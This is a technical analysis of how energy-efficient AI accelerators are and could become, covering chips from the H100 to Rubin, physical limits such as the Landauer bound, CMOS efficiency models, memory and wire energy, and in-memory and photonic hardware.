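| Chip | Rated power | 8-bit speed | FLOP/J at 8 bits | FLOP/J in its best format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 2.0 PFLOP/s | 2.8 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹² (8-bit) |
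| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 4.5 PFLOP/s | 4.5 × 10¹² | 9 × 10¹² (4-bit) |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800–2,300 W | about 17.5 PFLOP/s | 7.6–9.7 × 10¹² | 15–19 × 10¹² (4-bit) |
| Google TPUv7 (2025) | about 1,080 W | 4.6 PFLOP/s | 4.3 × 10¹² | 4.3 × 10¹² (8-bit) |

The TPU's power is an estimate. Google says a full system of 9,216 chips draws nearly 10 megawatts, and the estimate divides that by the number of chips, so it includes some of the network's power. Rubin's power range comes from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026). Nvidia rates Rubin at 35 PFLOP/s for training in 4-bit arithmetic, and its 8-bit speed in the table is assumed to be half that. Using the better-known figure of 50 PFLOP/s, which Sharma lists as a sparse speed, would make Rubin look about 40% more efficient.

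From the H100 to Rubin, efficiency at 8 bits rose about threefold in four years, or 32% a year. In each chip's best format, it rose about sixfold, or 57% a year. Over ten years, these rates would give gains of about 16-fold and 90-fold. The entire difference comes from the move from 8 bits to 4, and the higher forecast depends on a similar step every four years.

A longer comparison supports the lower rate. Slides from an ACM talk list the 2020 A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 400 watts, or 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule. Rubin, six years later, is about 5.5 times as efficient, a gain of 33% a year. The gap between formats is wider over a decade. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, without the matrix circuits, the H100 generation is only about six times as efficient as the K20X, compared with 170 times in 8-bit arithmetic.

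Sharma's conclusion that Rubin is not strictly more efficient than Blackwell depends on an overestimate of Blackwell's efficiency. The paper lists the B200, a Blackwell chip, at 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/J in 4-bit arithmetic. At 1,000 watts, that would mean 40 PFLOP/s, about twice the chip's rated speed even when that rating counts skipped multiplications by zero.

Smaller transistors improved efficiency by about 10% a year, which explains only a third of the growth at 8 bits. Most of the rest probably came from better chip design. The B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, even though the two use similar manufacturing processes. Part of the gain may also reflect how makers set their ratings, since rated power is a limit for the cooling system, not power measured at peak speed. Growth of about 30% a year at fixed precision is the best-supported starting point for a forecast, but no published breakdown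 shows how long the design gains can continue.

Peak FLOP/J does not determine cost either. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) tested Google's TPUv7 against Nvidia's B200 and B300 in 8-bit arithmetic and reported up to 50% better performance per dollar for the TPUv7, although its rated efficiency is almost the same as the B200's.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

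A chip sends a bit along a wire by charging or discharging the wire, which takes more energy the longer the wire is. Storing or reading the bit in a memory cell takes almost no energy, so nearly all the energy of a memory access goes to carrying the address to the cell and the data back. The following figures from Dally are for 32-bit numbers, and the arithmetic figures are for 45-nanometre chips.

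| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| Add two floating-point numbers | 0.9 picojoules |
| Multiply two floating-point numbers | 3.7 picojoules |
| Read a number from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits | 5 picojoules |
| Read a number from a large memory elsewhere on the chip | 50 picojoules |
| Read a number from a separate memory chip | 640 picojoules |

Reading one number from a separate memory chip takes as much energy as multiplying 170 pairs of numbers. Newer chips use less energy for both, but Patel and Singh report that the energy gap between moving data and calculating has not narrowed in proportion to transistor improvements. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor, shortens the wires but does not remove the problem.

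Chips reduce the energy needed to move data by using each number many times. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications but involves only 2n² input numbers, so each number takes part in n multiplications. If n is 1,000 and the chip can keep the data close by, it can spread the energy of one distant read over a thousand multiplications. Even so, memory and data movement took 53% of the energy in an experimental Nvidia accelerator, and arithmetic took 47%. If arithmetic took no energy, that chip would be only 1.9 times as efficient.

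A chip reaches its peak FLOP/J only if data always arrives in time. The roofline model, a standard way to estimate achieved speed, takes the smaller of the chip's peak speed and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations per byte fetched. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and fetch about 3.4 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it needs roughly 590 operations per byte to reach its peak. When a language model writes an answer for one user, each 8-bit weight fetched is used for only one multiplication and one addition, so the chip runs at no more than 6.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak. At full power, that would be about 10¹⁰ FLOP/J, lower than the rated efficiency of the K20X. Real services do far better, because the chip would draw less than full power and each fetch can serve many users at once.

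The same limit reduces the benefit of better transistors. *Defying Moore* models a chip that moves from 12- to 3-nanometre manufacturing with the same memory bandwidth. For a typical language model, 64% of the original running time depends on arithmetic, 26% on memory bandwidth and 10% on delays in passing data. Arithmetic becomes 14.5 times as fast, so the 64% falls to 4%. Bandwidth still takes 26%, and the delays fall to about 4%. The model therefore runs in 34% of the original time, or 2.9 times as fast, while three generations of Moore's law would suggest an eightfold gain.

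Sharma uses 10¹² FLOP/J as a realistic figure for 2026, to allow for data movement, cooling and idle circuits. The B200's peak is 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 8 bits. At 40% utilisation, in a data centre that draws twice as much power as its chips, it would achieve 0.9 × 10¹², which is close to Sharma's figure.

### How much denser transistors can become

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the chip industry's long-range forecast, predicts that transistors will soon stop shrinking. In an edition from the early 2020s, the narrowest wires reach a width of 8 nanometres in 2028 and get no narrower after that. Chipmakers would then raise density by stacking transistors in layers. The roadmap implies a final density of about a billion transistors per square millimetre in a single layer. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 100 million per square millimetre,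 which leaves room for roughly a tenfold increase before stacking.

More optimistic forecasters think stacking could go much further. Density on the most advanced chips has doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century, despite repeated predictions that this would stop. In 1999 the US industry warned in its roadmap that some of the problems of reaching 100 nanometres by 2005 had no known solutions, yet density rose about 300-fold over the next two decades. Flash memory already has well over a hundred layers. A block of silicon 30 millimetres square and 4 millimetres thick could hold a hundred layers of logic, each 40 micrometres thick. At the roadmap's final density, it would contain about 90 trillion transistors, more than a thousand times as many as an H100.

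Physics would allow density to rise another hundredfold. The block would contain about 2 billion silicon atoms per transistor, but a cube about 120 atoms wide, the width of one of the roadmap's final transistors, contains fewer than 2 million. The hundredfold estimate allows ten times that volume for wiring and power.

These calculations show that there is physical room, but they don't show that anyone can fill it at a reasonable price. Flash makers etch many layers at once, while layers of logic need far more separate steps. According to the roadmap, stacking will make cost and the share of working chips major concerns. Heat is another problem, because a hundred layers that each produced as much heat as an H100 would release 70 kilowatts from about 8 square centimetres. Cooling channels inside the chip could remove some of that heat, but the chip would still need a hundred times as much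 electricity as one H100. Density alone increases how much computing fits in a given space but leaves FLOP/J unchanged.

Stacking memory on top of a processor saves energy by shortening the wires, and a chip with more transistors can run each one more slowly at a lower voltage. The energy of switching a transistor is proportional to the square of the voltage. Dally's 2023 slides describe a tiny 5-nanometre test chip that worked at anything from 1.05 volts down to 0.46, a range over which switching energy falls about fivefold. At the lowest voltage it did 96 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about ten times the B200's peak. The test conditions were favourable, since half the inputs were zeros and the chip lacked the HBM and network links of a full GPU. Lowering the voltage also slowed the chip's clock from 1,760 megahertz to 152, so at the slow end a data centre would need about 12 times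 as much silicon for the same speed. Newer manufacturing would do little to offset the expense of the extra silicon, since *Defying Moore* estimates that the cost per transistor fell by only about 4% between the 5- and 3-nanometre generations.

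## How efficient conventional chips could become

Conventional chips could probably do a few hundred times as much calculation per joule as they do today before reaching physical limits. The most detailed estimate comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the silicon transistor technology used in nearly all digital processors. Their central estimate of the limit is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of five. For 8-bit arithmetic, the same limit is about 300 times the efficiency of the average AI chip installed at the end of 2026.

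### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and a circuit resets it to 0 whatever it held. The cell had two possible states and now has one. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states and k is Boltzmann's constant, so the cell's entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero. Total entropy can't fall, according to the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so the reset must release at least kT ln 2 of heat.

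The Landauer limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is temperature. At 300 kelvin (27°C), this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the difference is much smaller than the other uncertainties. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, about 250 million times the limit for erasing one bit.

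An operation can erase several bits. According to *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, an essay on the physics of computing, multiplying two 8-bit numbers need not erase more than 16 bits, one for each input bit. By the same count, a 4-bit multiplication need not erase more than eight. The Landauer limit would then allow more than 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about two million times as many as Nvidia's Rubin chip can do. No conventional chip could come close, because transistors running on so little energy would make constant errors.

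### Why a reliable transistor needs more energy

A switched-off transistor holds electrons back with an energy barrier. Heat keeps the electrons moving at random, and the chance that one has enough energy to cross a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2 high, the chance is one half, and the transistor can't store anything.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. To make only one error a year, it could make only one in about 5 × 10²⁶ switches. For that error rate, the formula gives a barrier of 61 kT, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 90 times the Landauer limit.

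Ho and colleagues use a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, or 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, based on several earlier studies. The low end looks optimistic, because at that energy the same formula gives one error in every 1,400 switches, and correcting so many errors would also take energy.

Conventional circuits charge each transistor from a supply at a fixed voltage and then drain the charge away, so nearly all the stored energy becomes heat. As the essay on the brain points out, physics requires only kT ln 2 of the energy used for a reliable bit to become heat, and a circuit could in principle recover the rest. Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only conventional circuits, not reversible computing, which would recover this energy.

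### The energy of one operation

The model of Ho and colleagues adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

E = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

Here N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation, and Q is the energy per switch. The model assumes that each switch also charges one wire of length L. C is the wire's capacitance per metre, meaning the charge each metre holds per volt, and V is the supply voltage. The number of operations per joule is 1/E.

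| Input | Lowest value | Highest value | Effect on energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches per 4-bit operation (N) | 30 | 3,000 | 100-fold |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts | 36-fold |
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | 33-fold |
| Wire length per switch (L) | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 15-fold |
| Capacitance of the wire (C) | 0.2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm | 10-fold |

**Transistors.** The lowest value of N is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. Its 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders need 368 transistors in total. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300 to allow for a tighter design and assume that a tenth of them switch in each operation. The highest value, 3,000, assumes ten times as many transistors, to allow for control circuits and other overhead, and that all of them switch. An overhead of this size is realistic. The H100 has about 148,000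 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times the roughly 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier.

Multiplying N by Q gives between 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. If only the transistors used energy, a chip could do between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

The capacitance of on-chip wires has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, and the industry's 2022 roadmap expected no reduction over the following 15 years. Better insulation could lower it about fourfold at most, and thinner wires have more resistance, which slows signals. The tenfold reduction assumed at the bottom of the range is therefore deliberately generous.

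Ho and colleagues estimate the length of wire per switch from the H100's power. If wires used all 700 watts and a tenth of the transistors switched in each cycle, there would be about 240 nanometres of wire per switch. This is five times the 48-nanometre gate pitch (the spacing between neighbouring transistors) in 3-nanometre manufacturing. They keep this ratio and assume the pitch falls to between 38 nanometres, the roadmap's figure for 2037, and 2.5 nanometres, close to the size of a few atoms.

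With these inputs, wires alone would allow between 2.4 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, but the paper gives a range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸. A rough recalculation from the same inputs comes close to the paper's central estimate, so the error seems to affect only the range.

**Leakage.** In older flat designs, each transistor leaked about 10 nanoamperes when off. At that rate, a chip with as many transistors as the H100 would waste 520 watts. FinFETs, whose channel stands up like a fin so that the gate can control it from three sides, leak about 50,000 times less, so the same chip would lose about 0.01 watts. Ho and colleagues conclude that leakage is negligible as long as the voltage doesn't fall too low, and leave it out of the formula.

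### The central estimate and its range

Ho and colleagues combined the inputs in a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each. The draws were spread evenly across each range on a logarithmic scale, so N was as likely to fall between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000. They also allowed for unknown links between the inputs, which widened the spread of results.

The simulation's central result is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, lower than the midpoint for transistors alone (1.9 × 10¹⁶) or wires alone (1.8 × 10¹⁶). Adding the two energies at their midpoints would give about 9 × 10¹⁵. The simulated figure is lower still because in most draws one of the two energies is much larger than the other and makes up most of the total.

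The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. Ho and colleagues summarise the remaining gain as 50 to 1,000 times, about one standard deviation either side of the central estimate. There should be about a one in three chance that the true limit lies outside that range.

The number of switches per operation contributes most to the uncertainty. Its range is the widest, and it multiplies both the transistor and the wire energy. The supply voltage comes next, because the wire energy depends on its square. Designers choose both, but they must keep the chip fast, reliable and useful for more than one task.

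Ho and colleagues give a 50% chance that efficiency gains will stop before about 200-fold. They do not state a probability for a thousandfold gain, but their figures imply about 16% if the possible gains follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

### Headroom over the chips of 2026

The 200-fold figure compares the limit with the H100's efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic, 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. Ho and colleagues convert their 4-bit limit to 16 bits by assuming that energy rises with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the 16-bit limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. Dividing the 4-bit limit directly by the H100's 16-bit efficiency would give about 3,400, overstating the headroom 16-fold.

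The same method works for newer chips. Nvidia gives Rubin's 8-bit speed as 17.5 PFLOP/s, the figure assumed earlier, and its 16-bit speed as 4. According to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, customers can run the chip at 1,800 watts for the best efficiency or at 2,300 watts for the highest speed. At 8 bits the steps are:

1. The limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ / 4 = 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J.
2. Rubin's peak efficiency is 17.5 × 10¹⁵ / 2,300 = 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J, or 9.7 × 10¹² if it draws 1,800 watts.
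3. The headroom is the first figure divided by the second, or 120 to 155.

Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes another 2026 accelerator, which does over 10 PFLOP/s at 4 bits and over 5 at 8 bits on 750 watts.

| Chip and number format | Limit (FLOP/J) | Chip's peak (FLOP/J) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹² | 420 |
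| Rubin, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 130–170 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 7.6–9.7 × 10¹² | 120–155 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | 240–310 |
| Maia 200, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 6.7 × 10¹² | 180 |
| Maia 200, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 350 |

Rubin's headroom at 1,800 watts is slightly larger than the table shows, because the chip runs somewhat below its top speed at that setting.

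The headroom is about twice as large at 4 bits as at 8 because the conversion assumes that going from 8 bits to 4 cuts energy use fourfold, while Rubin and Maia 200 only double their speed. If energy use rose only in proportion to the number of bits, the 8-bit limit would be twice as high and the headroom would be about the same at both precisions. The conversion alone makes the result uncertain by a factor of two.

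A thousandfold increase in the world's stock of computing power is measured from the average installed chip, which is less efficient than Rubin. The stock at the end of 2026 has a peak speed of about 10²³ FLOP/s at 8 bits and draws about 25 GW, so it averages 4 × 10¹² FLOP/J. The limit is about 300 times as high. Replacing every older chip with Rubin would roughly double average efficiency, and the remaining 140-fold gain would have to come from chips that don't exist yet. Allowing for the factor of five either way, the limit is between 60 and 1,500 times the current average. If the inputs are sound, there is about a one-in-five chance that efficiency alone could deliver a thousandfold increase.

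### What the estimate assumes about future chips

We can check the formula against Rubin. The chip has 336 billion transistors and runs at 2.38 billion cycles a second, or about 23,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation completed per cycle. If a tenth of them switch, N is about 2,300. With today's wires and a 0.7-volt supply, the formula gives 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, close to Rubin's actual 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³. The same calculation for the H100 gives only half its actual power, so the close match for Rubin is partly luck. But the formula is accurate to within a factor of about two for existing chips, and the uncertainty about future chips is much larger than that.

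| Input | Rubin, estimated | Roadmap for 2037 | Midpoint of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 2,300 | – | 300 |
| Wire length per switch | 240 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Capacitance of the wire | 2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm | 0.6 pF/cm |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 V | 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

The midpoint goes far beyond the industry's plans. On the roadmap's figures, shorter wires would cut energy use by a factor of 1.26 and the lower voltage by a factor of 1.36, together improving efficiency only 1.7-fold by 2037. If designers also cut the number of switches per operation from 2,300 to 300, a chip could reach about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule, 12 to 16 times Rubin's efficiency. Most of that gain would come from the simpler circuits.

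Roadmaps can underestimate progress, as they have for transistor density. But an efficiency gain of more than about 15-fold would still require smaller transistors, lower voltages or lower capacitance than the roadmap projects.

### The argument over wires

A 2004 study cited by Ho and colleagues found that wires used about half of a chip's switching energy, and their share has probably grown since. Shalf (2025), in *Codesign for Energy Efficient Computing*, explains that a transistor becomes more efficient as it shrinks but a wire of a given length does not. If this applied to every wire, smaller transistors would soon bring almost no gain in efficiency.

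Sending a signal along a millimetre of wire takes the same energy even when transistors move closer together, but this limits efficiency mainly for wires that cross the chip. The wires between neighbouring transistors get shorter, so each signal takes less energy. The model of Ho and colleagues relies on this effect. It includes only the wires inside an arithmetic unit and uses them to represent the whole chip, so its result is too optimistic for a chip that sends a lot of data over longer distances.

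A separate dispute is over whether physics sets a minimum energy per millimetre of wire. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the energy efficiency of brains and computers, argues that it does and that today's chips are already close to it. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* disputes this. It argues that a transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a receiver could pick out a signal of only 0.7 millivolts from the electrical noise on a wire. Chips use the same voltage for both because it is simple. The energy per signal rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires use roughly half a million times as much energy as they need.

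The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because the essay's own estimate for wires at 500 millivolts is similar to the losses in actual chips. Both imply that conventional wires have little room to improve at today's voltage. Reducing the losses much further would require a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Researchers have built some of these devices in the laboratory, but according to the essay they are unlikely to appear in commercial chips soon. They also fall outside Ho and colleagues' definition of a conventional chip. The argument therefore supports treating wire energy as a real constraint on conventional chips, though an engineering one.

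### Memory and the rest of the data centre

Memory is the model's most serious omission. Reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules today, according to figures collected by Ho and colleagues. At the central estimate of the limit, a 4-bit operation would take 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, so reading a 4-bit number from today's memory would use as much energy as 94,000 operations. For Rubin, the same read uses as much energy as about 350 operations.

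Using each number 94,000 times would spread this energy over more calculations, but the chip would have to work on blocks of about 94,000 by 94,000 numbers. Each block takes up more than 4 gigabytes and would have to be stored right beside the arithmetic circuits. Memory would therefore have to become much more efficient too. Suppose memory and data movement use half of a chip's energy, roughly as in the experimental Nvidia accelerator described earlier. If arithmetic became 300 times as efficient and memory only 30 times, the whole chip would become 55 times as efficient.

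Today's chips often run well below their peak speed while waiting for data. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) tested early Rubin systems on the language model DeepSeek R1. The systems did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, although peak 4-bit operations per watt rose by no more than 2.7 times. Faster memory, better networks and better software can raise useful work per joule even when peak FLOP/J stays the same, but only until chips run close to their peak.

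The model also leaves out everything in a data centre except the processor. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs. At 1,800 watts each, they use 72 megawatts, which leaves 28 for other processors, networking, cooling and losses. If GPUs became 140 times as efficient and everything else still used 28 megawatts, the site would do only 3.5 times as much computing per joule.

That outcome is unlikely, because other processors and network switches are also CMOS chips that can benefit from the same improvements, and cooling needs fall as chips produce less heat. Sending data between chips is harder to improve. It takes between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹¹ joules per bit today, and that energy depends more on distance than on transistor size. Applying the full 300-fold gain to a whole data centre assumes that communication improves about as much as arithmetic, which the model does not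 support.

### Lower voltage needs more silicon

The model calculates energy per operation but sets no minimum speed. This matters because lowering the voltage, one of the surest ways to save energy, also slows the chip.

Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues (2004), in *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling*, explain how supply voltage affects a chip's energy use and speed. At ordinary voltages, the energy per switch is proportional to V², where V is the supply voltage, and the delay is proportional to V / (V − Vₜ)^1.3, where Vₜ is the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, lowering the supply from 0.7 volts to 0.4 cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 3.1 but makes each chip 3.5 times slower. A data centre with the same electricity supply could then do 3.1 times as much computing, but it would need almost 11 times as many chips.

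Below the threshold voltage, delay grows exponentially as the voltage falls, because at room temperature each reduction of 60 millivolts cuts a transistor's current by a factor of up to ten. The chip leaks throughout each operation, so slower operations lose more energy to leakage. Zhai and colleagues simulated a chain of 50 simple gates and found that leakage energy overtook switching energy at 180 millivolts. Total energy was lowest at about 200 millivolts and rose below that. Circuits with fewer active transistors reach their minimum energy at a higher voltage, because the idle transistors keep leaking.

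The model's voltage range extends down to 0.1 volts, half of this minimum. At 0.1 volts, a transistor passes at most about 46 times as much current when on as when off, which leaves little margin for the small differences between billions of transistors. Another analysis that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to keep leakage low and 0.3 to drive enough current. Raising the voltage from the model's midpoint of 0.24 volts to 0.5, with the other inputs at their midpoints, would lower the limit by a factor of 2.6. The headroom over the stock of 2026 would then be about 110-fold instead of 300-fold.

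Nvidia's 5-nanometre test chip, described earlier, already achieves part of the possible gain by running slowly. At its lowest voltage, it does five to six times as many 4-bit operations per joule as Rubin, but still only about one-fiftieth of the central limit.

A forecast must assume the same voltage when estimating chips' efficiency and the total computing power factories can produce. Lowering the voltage makes a chip more efficient but slower, so combining the FLOP/J of a low-voltage chip with the speed of a faster one would overstate what a given number of chips can do.

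### When economic limits arrive first

Electricity is usually too cheap to justify buying many more chips to save power. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. In the example above, lowering the voltage would save about $2,000 of electricity but require 2.5 more chips. Even if each extra chip cost only $3,000, a tenth of the market price, the buyer would lose over $5,000. Chipmakers therefore have reason to stop well short of the most efficient design that physics allows.

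Electricity shortages can change this calculation, because a company that can't get more power for its data centre may value extra computing at far more than the electricity for it would cost. Chu and colleagues report that several large buyers already run their GPUs below full power, partly because electricity is scarce. Switching a Rubin rack from its efficient setting to its fast one raises its power use by 20% but its performance by much less.

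As silicon gets cheaper, electricity will make up a larger share of the cost of computing, so designs that save electricity will become more attractive. For a fixed electricity price, the limit on FLOP/J sets a minimum cost per operation, however cheap chips become.

If efficiency keeps growing by 30 to 40% a year, chips would take 15 to 19 years to reach the physical limit, a 140-fold gain over Rubin, in the early to mid-2040s. Ten years at those rates would bring a 14- to 29-fold gain. But the roadmap's figures for wires and voltage, together with the simpler circuits assumed above, would allow only a 6- to 8-fold gain over Rubin in 8-bit arithmetic, or 12- to 16-fold if energy rises only in proportion to the number of bits. A gain of about 10-fold over Rubin, or 20-fold over the average chip installed at the end of 2026, is therefore a more realistic planning figure for the mid-2030s than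 the physical limit.

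## Hardware that could pass the limits of conventional chips

Several kinds of hardware could in principle do more calculation per joule than conventional chips ever will. Some calculate inside their own memory, some use light, and others use superconducting circuits or random noise. Researchers often report efficiencies far above those of Nvidia's GPUs, but most of the gap disappears in a fair comparison. The results so far don't justify including any of these technologies in a forecast for the mid-2030s.

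### How to test a claimed breakthrough

Chip designers usually give efficiency in TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt. One TOPS/W is 10¹² operations per joule, so Nvidia's Rubin does 7.6 to 9.7 TOPS/W at 8 bits and 15 to 19 at 4 bits. Before comparing a new chip with Rubin, a reader should check five things:

1. whether the figure comes from a working chip or a simulation
2. what task the chip ran, and how much of that task it handled
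3. how many bits represented each number
4. whether the energy includes converting signals and fetching data from memory
5. how large the chip was, and whether a factory could make many of them

Precision alone can greatly change a chip's efficiency figure. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026), a paper on in-memory computing, discusses a circuit rated at 8,161 TOPS/W in 1-bit operations. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products, so the same circuit does about 128 TOPS/W at 8 bits.

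Efficiency figures also depend on which components they count. *Fully analog end-to-end online training with real-time adaptibility on integrated photonic platform* (2025) reports 1.2 TOPS/W for a light-based chip with its drivers and readout electronics, and 291 TOPS/W for a small neural network, based on the energy of individual components. The lower figure is based on about 32 billion operations a second at 27 milliwatts, and that speed is roughly two millionths of Rubin's 8-bit speed. According to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), published efficiencies for light-based chips span orders of magnitude, mainly because researchers make different assumptions and don't consistently count lasers, converters and calibration.

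A chip that handles only part of a task can save only the energy used for that part. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025) apply Amdahl's law to this limit in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*. If new hardware takes over a fraction x of the work, the whole task can improve by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x). With 90% of the work on the new chip, the limit is tenfold, even if that chip uses no energy.

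### Computing inside memory

An analogue in-memory chip stores each of a model's weights as the conductance of a memory cell. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance. The currents from all the cells in a column add up in a shared wire, so the chip can multiply a whole matrix by a list of inputs in one step, without moving the weights. A converter then turns each column's current into a digital number.

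*MEGATRON* (Nadalini, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured 57.5 TOPS/W on such a chip when multiplying one matrix by another, using 8-bit inputs and weights accurate to about 4 bits. Efficiency fell to 18.9 TOPS/W when the chip processed a single list of inputs at a time, as when a model writes an answer for one user. The chip holds only 2 million weights, so the researchers simulated a larger version to fit one layer of a language model with 135 million weights. In the simulation, writing text took about a tenth of the energy that the digital processors needed when they fetched weights from outside memory.

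The comparison by Nadalini and colleagues includes another 2026 chip with a higher rating, 113 to 170 TOPS/W at 8 bits, but that rating applies when 55 to 90% of the inputs are zero. If zeros took no energy, 113 TOPS/W with 55% zeros would be equivalent to about 51 TOPS/W with no zeros.

Small digital chips are about as efficient. Nvidia's 5-nanometre test chip, described earlier, reached 96 TOPS/W at 4 bits, or about 1,500 trillion one-bit products per joule. The analogue chip's 57.5 TOPS/W, with 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, works out to about 1,800 trillion. The analogue chip was made with a much older 28-nanometre process, so a newer version might be clearly more efficient than Nvidia's. Also, half of the inputs to Nvidia's chip were zeros, which raised its measured efficiency.

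Capacity is the main obstacle. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) increased it by joining a logic chip to layered flash memory. Their device holds 24 million weights at 4.8 million per square millimetre, about three times the density of the chip above. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would still need about 250 dies the size of an H100. With errors equivalent to 3-bit weights, the device achieved 4.2 TOPS/W, less than Rubin achieves at 8 bits. It sorted small images into ten categories with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 96.4% for the same model in software. With a hundred categories, its accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 79.8% in software.

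Narayanan and colleagues also list a fully digital in-memory chip from 2026 that achieves 63 TOPS/W at 8 bits, not counting the energy to reload its weights. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping memory close to the arithmetic, which conventional chips can also do. Analogue memory is also poorly suited to training, because training changes the weights constantly and engineers have to program analogue cells carefully to precise values.

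### Light-based chips

In a photonic chip, which computes with light, a modulator sets the brightness of a beam to represent an input. Another component lets through a fraction of the light to represent a weight, and a detector adds up the results. Light doesn't have to charge a wire as it travels, and several colours can share one channel. Most of the energy goes into producing the light and converting numbers between electronic and optical form. Multiplying n inputs by a matrix with n rows and n columns takes n² multiplications but only about 2n conversions, so larger matrices should be more efficient.

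In April 2025 the US company Lightmatter described a photonic processor that ran standard image and language models with nearly the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, it did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt. An H100 does about 1.4 trillion per watt at the same precision. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, explain that Lightmatter's processor uses light to distribute the inputs, while electronic circuits apply the weights and add up the results.

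Claims that photonic chips are faster than GPUs often concern delay rather than operations per joule. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that a Lightelligence chip solved an optimisation problem in five nanoseconds, 500 times as fast as the best GPU systems. This result is a measure of delay, and the chip used binary inputs.

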